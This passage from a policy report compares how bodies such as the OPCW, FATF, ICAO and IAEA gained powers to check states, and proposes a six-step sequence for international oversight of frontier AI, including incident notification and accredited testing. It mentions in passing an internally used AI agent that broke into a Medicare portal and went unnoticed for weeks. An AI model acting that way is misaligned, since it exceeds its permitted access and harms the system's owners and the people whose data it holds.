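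On 27 June the session defeated five amendments and then passed the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to the research institute SIPRI. Decisions of substance need two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count, so 71 of the 106 votes cast for or against were enough. Had all 26 abstainers voted no, the draft would have needed 88 votes and failed. The 82 states that approved the new function were only 42 per cent of the OPCW's members, so the decision depended a good deal on the counting rule and on governments that chose to abstain.

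The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructed the staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Elsewhere, the OPCW can help a state identify the perpetrators of a chemical attack on its territory if that state asks.

Russia's delegate expressed "categorical disagreement" and objected to what he called the politicization of the OPCW (Kalamanov, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, 2018). *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) argues that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the earlier joint team's work because that team was not its own. Russia also maintained that attribution belonged to the Security Council.

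Supporters relied on the general power of the OPCW's members to promote the convention's aims and oversee compliance. The decision was layering because it led to a new team, but it rested on a disputed reading of the convention's existing text. Supporters could cite the International Court of Justice's presumption in favour of such action, from its opinion on UN peacekeeping, while Russia could cite Judge Spender's warning about majorities in the same case.

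The decision provided no money or mechanism for the new work, so its opponents tried again to stop it at the regular conference in November 2018. Russia and China put forward a proposal that Al-Bab describes as apparently meant to obstruct the work. They failed, and the conference approved the funds. The body had usually worked by consensus, but the review conference that followed could not agree on a final document. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) calls this a negative political signal.

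The new team's first report, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. By early 2024 the team had issued four reports. Three blamed Syrian government forces and one blamed the Islamic State group. In April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. According to the blog The Trench, this was the first time in the convention's 24-year history that members had used its provision on measures against a violator. The blog also found that supporters of the suspension outnumbered opponents in every region.

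The Syrian government that fell in December 2024 never let the team in. Investigators relied on witnesses, satellite images, remains of munitions and samples that others had collected. They can name a perpetrator but cannot arrest or try anyone.

### Finance: peer review without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no founding treaty. The G7 set it up at a summit in Paris in 1989 to study money laundering and propose remedies, and expected it to finish the following year, but its members kept extending its mandate. They agreed on forty recommendations in 1990, began to review one another's compliance, and in 2000 published their first list of countries and territories that did not cooperate.

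The Bahamas was on that list. It passed new financial laws within months, and the FATF removed it in June 2001. So the FATF could already put pressure on states, including non-members, before it took on terrorism.

Seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF's 31 members held an emergency meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They extended its work to the financing of terrorism and issued new standards, which they called on all countries to adopt (BFSB's *FATF cracks down on terrorist financing* (2001)). No parliament had to ratify the changes. This was layering, because the members added special recommendations alongside the original forty and used the same reviews to check both.

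FATF reviews work much like those in aviation, except that the assessors come from other governments. They read a country's laws, interview its regulators, police and banks, and judge how well the system works in practice. FATF members then discuss and adopt the assessors' report. If the weaknesses are serious, the FATF monitors the country publicly until the country has dealt with them. In the year to mid-2019, the FATF added five countries or territories to this process and removed one, according to its annual report.

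The list is effective because banks act on it. A bank in London or New York that handles payments from a listed country has to check them more closely, and may decide that the business is not worth the extra work. Trade then becomes slower and more expensive for the country's companies. In the worst cases, the FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures.

The FATF's mandate was temporary for thirty years. In 2004 its 33 members renewed it for eight years, the longest term until then, partly because they had added terrorist financing to it (BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004)). Ministers made the mandate open-ended on 12 April 2019 (FATF (2019)). Direct membership has remained small, reaching 40 when Indonesia joined in 2023. However, the FATF's reviews cover more than 200 countries and territories through regional bodies that use the same standards (FATF's *Thirty Years*).

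Most of those governments had no vote on the standards. The FATF has partly made up for this by relying on the legal force of United Nations resolutions. A month before the Washington meeting, the Security Council had ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The FATF's history of its first three decades describes it as an achievement that Resolution 2462 of 2019 made one of the FATF's principles binding law (FATF).

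The FATF still cannot enter a bank or require a government to change a law, and its pressure works better on some countries than on others. Reviewers criticized the United States for years because the authorities often could not find out who owned American companies. Congress did not pass a law on the subject until 2021, and the FATF never listed the United States in the meantime. Listing a country warns banks about dealing with it, which would have little force against the United States because most of the world's banks need dollars from it.

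### How the routes compare

| Body | Route | Trigger | Consent required | Source of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, 1998 | Layering (audit programme) | More accidents, and American checks on foreign regulators | Consensus in the Assembly, then an agreement with each state | Access to foreign airports, published results |
| IAEA, 1992–95 | Conversion (wider use of existing agreements) | Iraq's secret programme, then North Korea | No objection from the Board strong enough to stop it | Existing legal duties, referral to the Security Council |
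| IAEA, 1997 | Layering (optional protocol) | The same | The Board's approval, then each state's own agreement | Access to nuclear supplies, political pressure |
| OPCW, 2018 | Layering, on a disputed reading of the treaty | Attacks in Syria and Salisbury, and a Russian veto | Two thirds of votes cast | Publicity, loss of rights in the OPCW, other states' sanctions |
| FATF, 2001 | Layering (new recommendations) | The attacks of 11 September | Agreement among 31 members | Access to foreign banks |

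The time each body took depended heavily on who had to agree. The FATF took seven weeks, and the OPCW took about seven months from the Russian veto. ICAO and the IAEA's protocol each took about six years. The faster decisions also had less support. Russia still rejects the OPCW's new function, while ICAO has audited nearly all its members.

Hanrieder's scheme fits these cases fairly well. The coalition behind the OPCW decision had the votes and much of the money, so she would expect deliberate reform, and the reform survived an attempt to deny it funding. ICAO fits too, because the states with the largest aviation markets wanted the audits and nobody organized a majority against them. Her scheme explains less about the IAEA's first step, where the main question was what an existing agreement allowed.

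#### What the four had in common

All four bodies worked in fields where states could withhold something valuable, but this gives some of them more leverage than others. Airlines need landing rights and banks need foreign partners, so a country can lose business after a bad review by ICAO or the FATF. The IAEA gets some leverage from exporters of nuclear goods, who can refuse to sell. The OPCW has the least, because a government prepared to gas its own citizens is unlikely to stop because it loses its vote in the organisation.

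A shocking event came first in three of the four cases. The exception was aviation, where a trend had been worsening and the United States had started to act alone. States found ICAO's audits attractive partly because the alternative was to be judged by the Americans. This suggests that unilateral action by a state with a large market can sometimes lead states to accept international oversight, as a disaster can.

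Rich states could pay the modest sums involved. The aviation programme's first three years cost less than one small airliner. Skilled people were scarcer than money. ICAO depends on experts that governments lend it, and the FATF's assessors come from its members' ministries and regulators.

Each body also had a technical method that gave roughly the same result whoever applied it, such as a checklist, an isotope measurement or the analysis of a chemical sample. Without such a method, a state that receives a bad report can dismiss it as political. Russia still called the OPCW's findings political, but other members could look at the evidence and disagree.

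Less obviously, someone had already carried out each function before it became permanent or compulsory. ICAO had done 70 voluntary audits. IAEA inspectors had searched Iraq under a special Security Council mandate, and states had helped to test the new techniques. The joint team in Syria had shown that investigators could attribute chemical attacks, and the FATF had been reviewing its own members for a decade. The IMF followed the same pattern, with voluntary consultations in the 1960s that became a duty in 1978. In every case members had seen the function at work before they decided on it, which must have made it harder to argue that it would be disastrous.

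#### Building on a duty that already exists

The founding treaties of ICAO, the IAEA and the OPCW mattered mainly because they placed duties on states. States had already promised to meet aviation standards, declare their nuclear material and never use chemical weapons. The new powers only let these bodies check whether states kept their promises, so a state that opposed them had to explain why it accepted the rule but not the checking.

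No treaty of similar reach defines what states must ensure about frontier AI models, so an auditor could check only voluntary promises and national laws. States would have to agree on those duties as well as on how to check compliance, and the speed of the three treaty-based cases is probably a poor guide to how long that would take.

The FATF shows that a group of governments can write standards first and then spread them without a treaty of its own, although it had the backing of the G7's banking systems. It is weaker evidence that a field can do without binding rules, because it relied on a 1988 UN drugs convention that already required states to make laundering drug money a crime.

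### The cases that did not make the list

This section includes only bodies that gained these powers, so it is a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed. Suppose that 50 bodies had sought similar powers, 40 of them after a shocking event, and that four of those 40 succeeded while the other ten bodies all failed. Every success would have followed a shock, but so would 36 failures, meaning that nine in ten attempts made after a shock failed. Nobody has compiled the real numbers. Failed attempts are also harder to find, because successful programmes publish reports, while a proposal rejected in committee may leave only a line in the minutes.

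The Biological Weapons Convention is one of the better-documented failures. Its 1972 founding treaty clearly banned biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. A shock came in 1992, when Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge secret programme in breach of the ban. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States that autumn, but the attacks did not revive the draft.

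The failed case differed from the successful ones in at least two ways. A laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample and destroy it within hours, so inspectors had no method as convincing as an isotope measurement. The negotiators also needed consensus, whereas the OPCW's members decided by vote in June 2018. With only one failure to compare, we can't tell which difference mattered more, or whether American opposition alone would have caused the failure.

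The World Health Organization's experience after Covid-19 suggests that the shared features are not always enough. It had a treaty, rich members, scientists who knew how to investigate an outbreak, and a pandemic that had killed millions. Its experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 on terms agreed with China and did not get all the raw data they asked for. The pandemic agreement that members adopted in May 2025 gives the organization no right to inspect and states that its secretariat has no authority to direct national laws. The organization lacked leverage, since few governments were willing to restrict trade or travel with a country merely because it would not share its records.

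One overlooked success is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which has carried out compulsory audits of its members since February 2016. IMO's *Report on the implementation of the Scheme* counts 69 audits by 2019. Like ICAO, the IMO began with voluntary audits, but it then wrote the duty to be audited into its main conventions. Shipping's rule that technical amendments take effect by default made this much easier than amending the UN Charter.

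Even the four successes were partial. Aviation officials rejected a blacklist in 1997, and the nuclear powers kept most of their own facilities closed to inspectors. A fairer estimate of the odds of success would use a list of proposals made before anyone knew the outcomes, perhaps from the agendas of several organizations' assemblies over twenty years, and count how many led to active inspections or reviews.

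## Choosing a host body and a sequence of steps for frontier AI

No existing international body combines near-universal membership, access to frontier models and the support of the leading developers' home governments. Choosing a host body therefore means doing without at least one of these or dividing the work among several bodies.

### Four candidates compared

Four candidate host bodies already do substantial work on AI. They differ most in who can block a new function and in how directly their work involves frontier models.

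| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | OECD with the G7 | ITU | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto possibilities | Few: a majority can pass a resolution | Many: decisions need consensus | Many in practice: members usually seek consensus | Any member can refuse to take part, but cannot stop the others |
| Discretion | Low: summaries of research on non-military AI, no policy advice | Moderate: staff help to design the questionnaire | Low: AI only as it bears on telecommunications | High: a short mission statement and no treaty |
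| Formal power | The majority of 193 states | Each member | 194 states, with one vote each | Each of ten members |
| Material power | Mainly the United States and China | Mainly the United States | Mainly the United States and China | Mainly the United States and the United Kingdom |
| Present rung on the ladder | Convening, scientific assessment | Self-reporting | Convening, voluntary standards | Shared test methods, and tests by members when developers agree |
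| Likeliest route | Layering | Layering | Layering, with some drift | Conversion |

The UN's rules make additions easy, but a vote in late November suggests that an addition may achieve little. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI and addresses support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December.

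The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom objected. The supporters had 58 per cent of the votes cast, but the objectors are home to the three leading developers. Hanrieder expects a body to lose influence when a coalition has enough votes to override opponents who hold the resources.

The vote may overstate the division, since Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. If even supporters want to keep to those mandates, staff will find it hard to expand them by interpretation. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

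The United States can block any new function at the OECD and the G7, but it also has authority over most of the companies that answer the OECD's questionnaire. The network of institutes is the smallest candidate and the only one whose members test frontier models. It has no budget of its own, and any member can leave. The ITU is the weakest candidate because it has no evaluators and its mandate is limited to telecommunications. It could still write technical standards that the other bodies need, such as a common format for incident reports.

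The OECD and the network therefore look like the best pair to start with. The OECD could collect reports and incident notices while the institutes test models. The main drawback is that China belongs to neither. Someone who thinks Chinese participation matters more than access to American models could reasonably prefer the UN, which has built a "universal forum" according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The center also notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them.

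### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

American officials rejected global rules on AI throughout 2026 but accepted some forms of cooperation. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). On 1 September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies before the leaders' summit in Miami in December (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

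President Donald Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Accounts of his wording differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Only the first wording leaves room for strict national law. In both accounts he also said that AI had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully.

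The United States has nonetheless agreed to exchange warnings with China. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and that the Chinese State Council's statement uses the term "AI". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) cites experts who considered such working-level contacts important.

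Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Ten days later he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

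China is more open to international oversight, at least in principle. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit, Xi called on China and the United States to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. China has also backed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish it (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

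None of these statements would give foreign evaluators access to a Chinese or American developer. China's support for UN oversight has not yet required it to make any concessions, because no UN body has asked to examine a Chinese model. The American request to the G20 concerned new bodies, but the United States also tried to keep one of the oldest, the ITU, from taking on a role in AI governance. It is more likely to accept a function that its officials can describe as security cooperation or measurement than one they would call regulation.

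### How many developers a scheme would cover

Coverage depends on which developers one counts. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies. A wider group of twelve also includes developers whose models are somewhat weaker or compete mainly on price.

| Home state | Leading developers | Others in the wider group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Amazon, Meta, xAI |
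| China | None | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |
| France | None | Mistral |

Suppose that every other relevant state joins a scheme, and that each government that joins makes all its developers take part. The coverage then depends on two countries:

| Who joins | Leading developers covered | Wider group covered |
|---|---|---|
| The United States but not China | 3 of 3 (100%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
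| China but not the United States | 0 of 3 (0%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Both | 3 of 3 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Neither | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The choice of companies for the wider list is a matter of judgement, but removing Amazon and ByteDance, or adding Microsoft and Tencent, changes no share by more than two percentage points. The last row slightly understates what other states could do, because Google's main AI laboratory has its headquarters in London, where British law applies.

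Counting companies also treats them as equally important. If only one developer has a model that can carry out a particular kind of attack, a scheme covers all of that danger or none of it, depending on whether it includes that developer, until others catch up. At present that developer would most likely be American, so the 58 per cent figure understates the value of American membership. Chinese membership would become essential once a Chinese developer had a model with the same ability.

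Testing is easier in one respect than these figures imply, because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and test it without permission from the company or from Beijing. Institutes could therefore examine many Chinese models even if China stayed out. But they could test them only after release, when nobody can recall the copies, and they could not examine models that the companies keep to themselves.

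The bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing could in principle cover 11 of the 12 developers, all except Mistral. But only those two governments would receive the warnings, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach through this channel.

### Can market access replace a home state's consent?

States that host no leading developer still have leverage over companies that want to sell to their customers. The European Union already uses this leverage through its AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can request information from such companies, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

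A developer might accept independent tests to keep selling in countries that require them. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $60 billion in annual revenue, a quarter of it from those countries, and the tests and delays cost it $1 billion a year. If it refuses the tests, it loses $15 billion a year in sales. Even if only a fifth of that is profit, refusing costs $3 billion a year, three times as much as complying.

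Now suppose the developer's home government forbids it to show unreleased models to foreign evaluators, on grounds of national security. American officials could plausibly do this. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the Trump administration's scrutiny of frontier models before release is voluntary and that its benchmarking process is classified. The developer would have to obey. The countries that require tests could then either drop the requirement or do without the model while their competitors kept using it.

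The home government could also retaliate. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in November the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. The United States could use the same power over chips to put pressure on a government that shut out American models.

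The precedents from aviation and finance are not very encouraging, because market pressure there worked mainly on countries much weaker than the United States. A market rule for frontier AI would have to work mainly against American companies that had their government's support.

Market rules are also tied to products, so they can make a developer submit the model it sells, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was one OpenAI used internally. A government could also make sales conditional on access to internal models, but the developer and its home state would both resist that much harder. Market access can therefore substitute for a home state's consent when evaluators test products, but probably not when they want to see what a company does with models before it releases them, or with models it never releases.

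### A sequence of six steps

The following sequence puts the functions that need the least consent first. It uses the OECD and the network as hosts, but the steps would be similar with other hosts.

| Step | Route | Decision needed | Who could block it | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common reporting | Layering at the OECD | Agreement on new questions and a confidential annex | Any OECD or G7 member, and developers that leave answers blank | The second round of answers repeats public documents |
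| 2. Incident notification | Layering at the OECD | A definition, deadlines and a contact point in each country | The same members, and developers that fear lawsuits | Governments still learn of incidents from the press |
| 3. Testing by accredited national institutes | Conversion of the network's guidance into criteria, with accreditation as a new layer | Shared criteria, and access agreements with developers | Any developer, and the United States for its own institute | Institutes see models only after release |
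| 4. Mutual review | Layering in the network | Governments agree to assess one another and publish the results | Any government due for review | No report criticizes a major member |
| 5. Access on request | National law, or layering by an optional protocol | A legislature creates a right of access, or states ratify one | The developer's home state | Every request begins a new negotiation |
| 6. Consequences | New national procurement rules, then market law | Governments make purchases or sales conditional on cooperation | Governments that depend on the models, and home states that threaten retaliation | Every refusal ends in a waiver |

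#### Reporting and incident notices

The answers to the OECD's present questionnaire are public, so its first step should be to ask developers for information they will not publish. It would learn a great deal by asking whether each company uses models internally that are more capable than those it sells, who monitors the company's agents while they run, and how soon anyone reviews the records afterwards. The answers would go in a confidential annex to a few named officials in each participating government. The OECD could start with the three leading developers and invite Chinese companies on the same terms.

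Incident notification needs one deadline for looking for incidents and another for reporting them once discovered. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour reporting deadline alone would have led to a notice in mid-August. If OpenAI had also promised to review its agents' activity within 14 days, it might have found the breach by 3 July and reported it by 6 July, 66 days before it wrote to Services Australia. This assumes the review would have caught the breach, which is uncertain with billions of runs to search.

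The US-China channel is the closest thing to this step so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If both are still unknown by mid-2027, it will be fair to conclude that the channel has stalled. An OECD scheme could copy whatever definition of a serious incident the two governments agree on, so that developers do not have to apply two definitions.

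#### Accredited testing and mutual review

An institute would gain accreditation by showing that it can protect a developer's secrets and reproduce known results on a reference model. The other governments would then accept its findings. Developers would have a practical reason to agree. If ten institutes each want to test a new model before release, mutual recognition might reduce the number of sets of evaluators the company faces from ten to one or two.

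The American institute is the obvious candidate to test an American model, but other governments may not trust it to report bad news about American companies. It would help to have a joint team from the American institute and a second one chosen by lot from the other accredited institutes. If the United States refused to work with foreign testers, the other institutes would have to rely on their own agreements with developers.

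Mutual review, patterned on FATF's reviews, would examine governments rather than AI models. Reviewers from other countries would ask whether a government knows which frontier models companies are building on its territory, whether it can obtain information about them, and whether it passes on warnings. Countries with strong AI institutes and few frontier developers, such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore, could go first. Their reports would cover little frontier development, but other governments would see that a country can undergo a review without serious harm.

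#### The point at which voluntary measures run out

Voluntary measures are no longer enough at the fifth step, access on request. Until then, a developer or government can agree to each activity and withdraw if it changes its mind. With access on request, evaluators can examine a model, its records or a data centre without asking for consent each time. A company can promise this by contract, but it has the most reason to end the contract when evaluators are looking for something it would rather hide, which is also when the promise matters most.

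Government policy can be just as temporary. Chesterman recalls that the Biden administration adopted export controls on some advanced models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce them and moved to rescind the rule. An access scheme that rests on an executive order could disappear in the same way. A statute or a ratified treaty is harder to undo, though states can repeal statutes and withdraw from treaties.

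National law is the quicker way to create the right. If Congress required American developers to admit accredited evaluators, including foreign ones, one law would cover all three leading developers. Chinese law would have to do the same for China's developers. An optional protocol would let several states take on the same duty together, each on condition that the others do. That could matter to the United States and China, since neither will want to open its companies to evaluators unless the other does too. The AI Act already provides part of this right for models sold in Europe, so European institutes are the natural place to try it out.

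The limit is approximate. Only law can penalize a company for a late incident notice, so the second step will remain partly voluntary until a legislature acts. But procurement needs no treaty and often no new statute, so governments could put a testing clause in their contracts as soon as accredited institutes exist. The roughly 30 states that signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call could agree on the wording at one meeting, and they should not wait for the fifth step. However, a clause that affects only government purchases may be too small a threat to change a leading developer's behavior.

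### Adapt existing bodies, connect them, or found a new one

Researchers who favour existing bodies argue mainly that strengthening them is more feasible than creating a new one. Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), see competition between states and the weaknesses of international institutions as obstacles to an ambitious new body, so they would rather strengthen the loose set of institutions that already deals with AI. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick similarly expect a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions with none in charge.

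Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, goes further and doubts that a central institution would be desirable. His model is internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, an American coordination centre opened, but it did not become a world authority. Response teams multiplied across countries and industries, and in 1990 they formed an association to share what they learned. Komaitis wants AI institutes that work the same way, with accreditation, comparable tests and "pathways to controlled model access". An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a risk involving language or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

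This describes the third and fourth steps well. The analogy is weaker on access, because a team that responds to an attack on a network usually works for the network's owner and can look at anything, whereas an AI evaluator needs permission from the company it is judging. Komaitis acknowledges that control over AI is far more concentrated than control over the internet. A network of institutes cannot overcome a company's refusal unless a government gives it the means to do so.

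Chesterman doubts that governments will do so in normal times. He argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He also criticizes writing on AI governance for discussing what "we" should do when a few companies with different incentives make the most important decisions. He notes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to laws that comply with human rights but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

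Chesterman's argument is strongest for the fifth step, where a home state has to accept a duty it can easily avoid, and less convincing for the earlier steps. ICAO's audits, for example, did not need a single great disaster. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. That protocol was layered on a framework convention that states had signed two years earlier, when they could not yet agree on limits. It also lets its members tighten existing limits without new ratification.

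States could design a new agency's powers for frontier AI from the start, without stretching a mandate written for telephones or economic statistics. They could also include China, which is not a member of the OECD or the network, and give it and the United States the same duties. The Call asks states to explore this option. The organization that 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai shows that founding a new body is possible, but also that there is a risk each great power will support its own.

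Existing bodies are better suited to the first four steps because they can begin without ratification and already have staff and contacts with developers. Much of that advantage disappears at the fifth step. If states must negotiate binding duties anyway, an optional protocol to an old treaty may take as long as the charter of a new agency, and the OECD's limited membership becomes a handicap. Governments can therefore choose the final host later, but they should design the reports, test methods and accreditation so that another body can take them over.

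### Is gradual change too slow?

AI may change too fast for any of this to matter. One way to judge this objection is to calculate how far the computing needed for a dangerous ability would fall in the time earlier changes took, assuming it halves every eight months, as in the invented threshold example.

| Precedent | Time taken | Computing needed for the same ability at the end, if 100 at the start |
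|---|---|---|
| FATF adds terrorist financing, 2001 | 7 weeks | 87 |
| OPCW gains the power to name attackers, 2018 | 7 months | 55 |
| UN Charter amendments, 1963–65 | 20 months | 18 |
| Founding of the IAEA, 1953–57 | 3 years 8 months | 2.2 |
| ICAO's compulsory audits, and the IAEA's protocol | About 6 years | 0.2 |

If the process takes seven weeks or seven months, conditions at the end will still resemble those the negotiators discussed. After six years, building the same dangerous model would take a five-hundredth of the original computing power. Many more companies could then build it, and a scheme designed for twelve developers would miss most of them. The objection is therefore very strong against a sequence that moves at the pace of the aviation audits.

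The objection is at least as strong against creating a new agency. The IAEA, the usual model for a new AI agency, was established more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN, even though both superpowers came to support it. A new AI agency would start with one of the two leading powers opposed.

The first four steps need not be slow. Like the FATF's decision, they require agreement among tens of governments at most and no ratification. As a rough estimate, reporting and incident notices could start within a year and accredited testing within two, if the United States does not obstruct them. However, the FATF and the OPCW are optimistic comparisons, because both acted after a shocking event and could build on duties that states had already accepted. Governments can save time by preparing accreditation while the OECD negotiates its questionnaire. They can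 also avoid fixed technical thresholds, which quickly become outdated.

Early steps also shorten the response to a crisis. The FATF could act quickly in 2001 because its reviews already existed. If a frontier model causes a disaster in 2028, governments with accredited evaluators, a working incident channel and a draft protocol could turn to the fifth step at once. Governments without these would spend the months of greatest public attention arguing about definitions. In this respect, Chesterman's view of crises is a reason to begin the gradual steps now.

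This answer fails if the first serious disaster comes before the preparation is done, or is too severe to recover from. In that case only national governments could act in time. The US or Chinese government could order a company on its territory to shut down a model within a day, but only if its officials knew the model existed and the company still controlled it.
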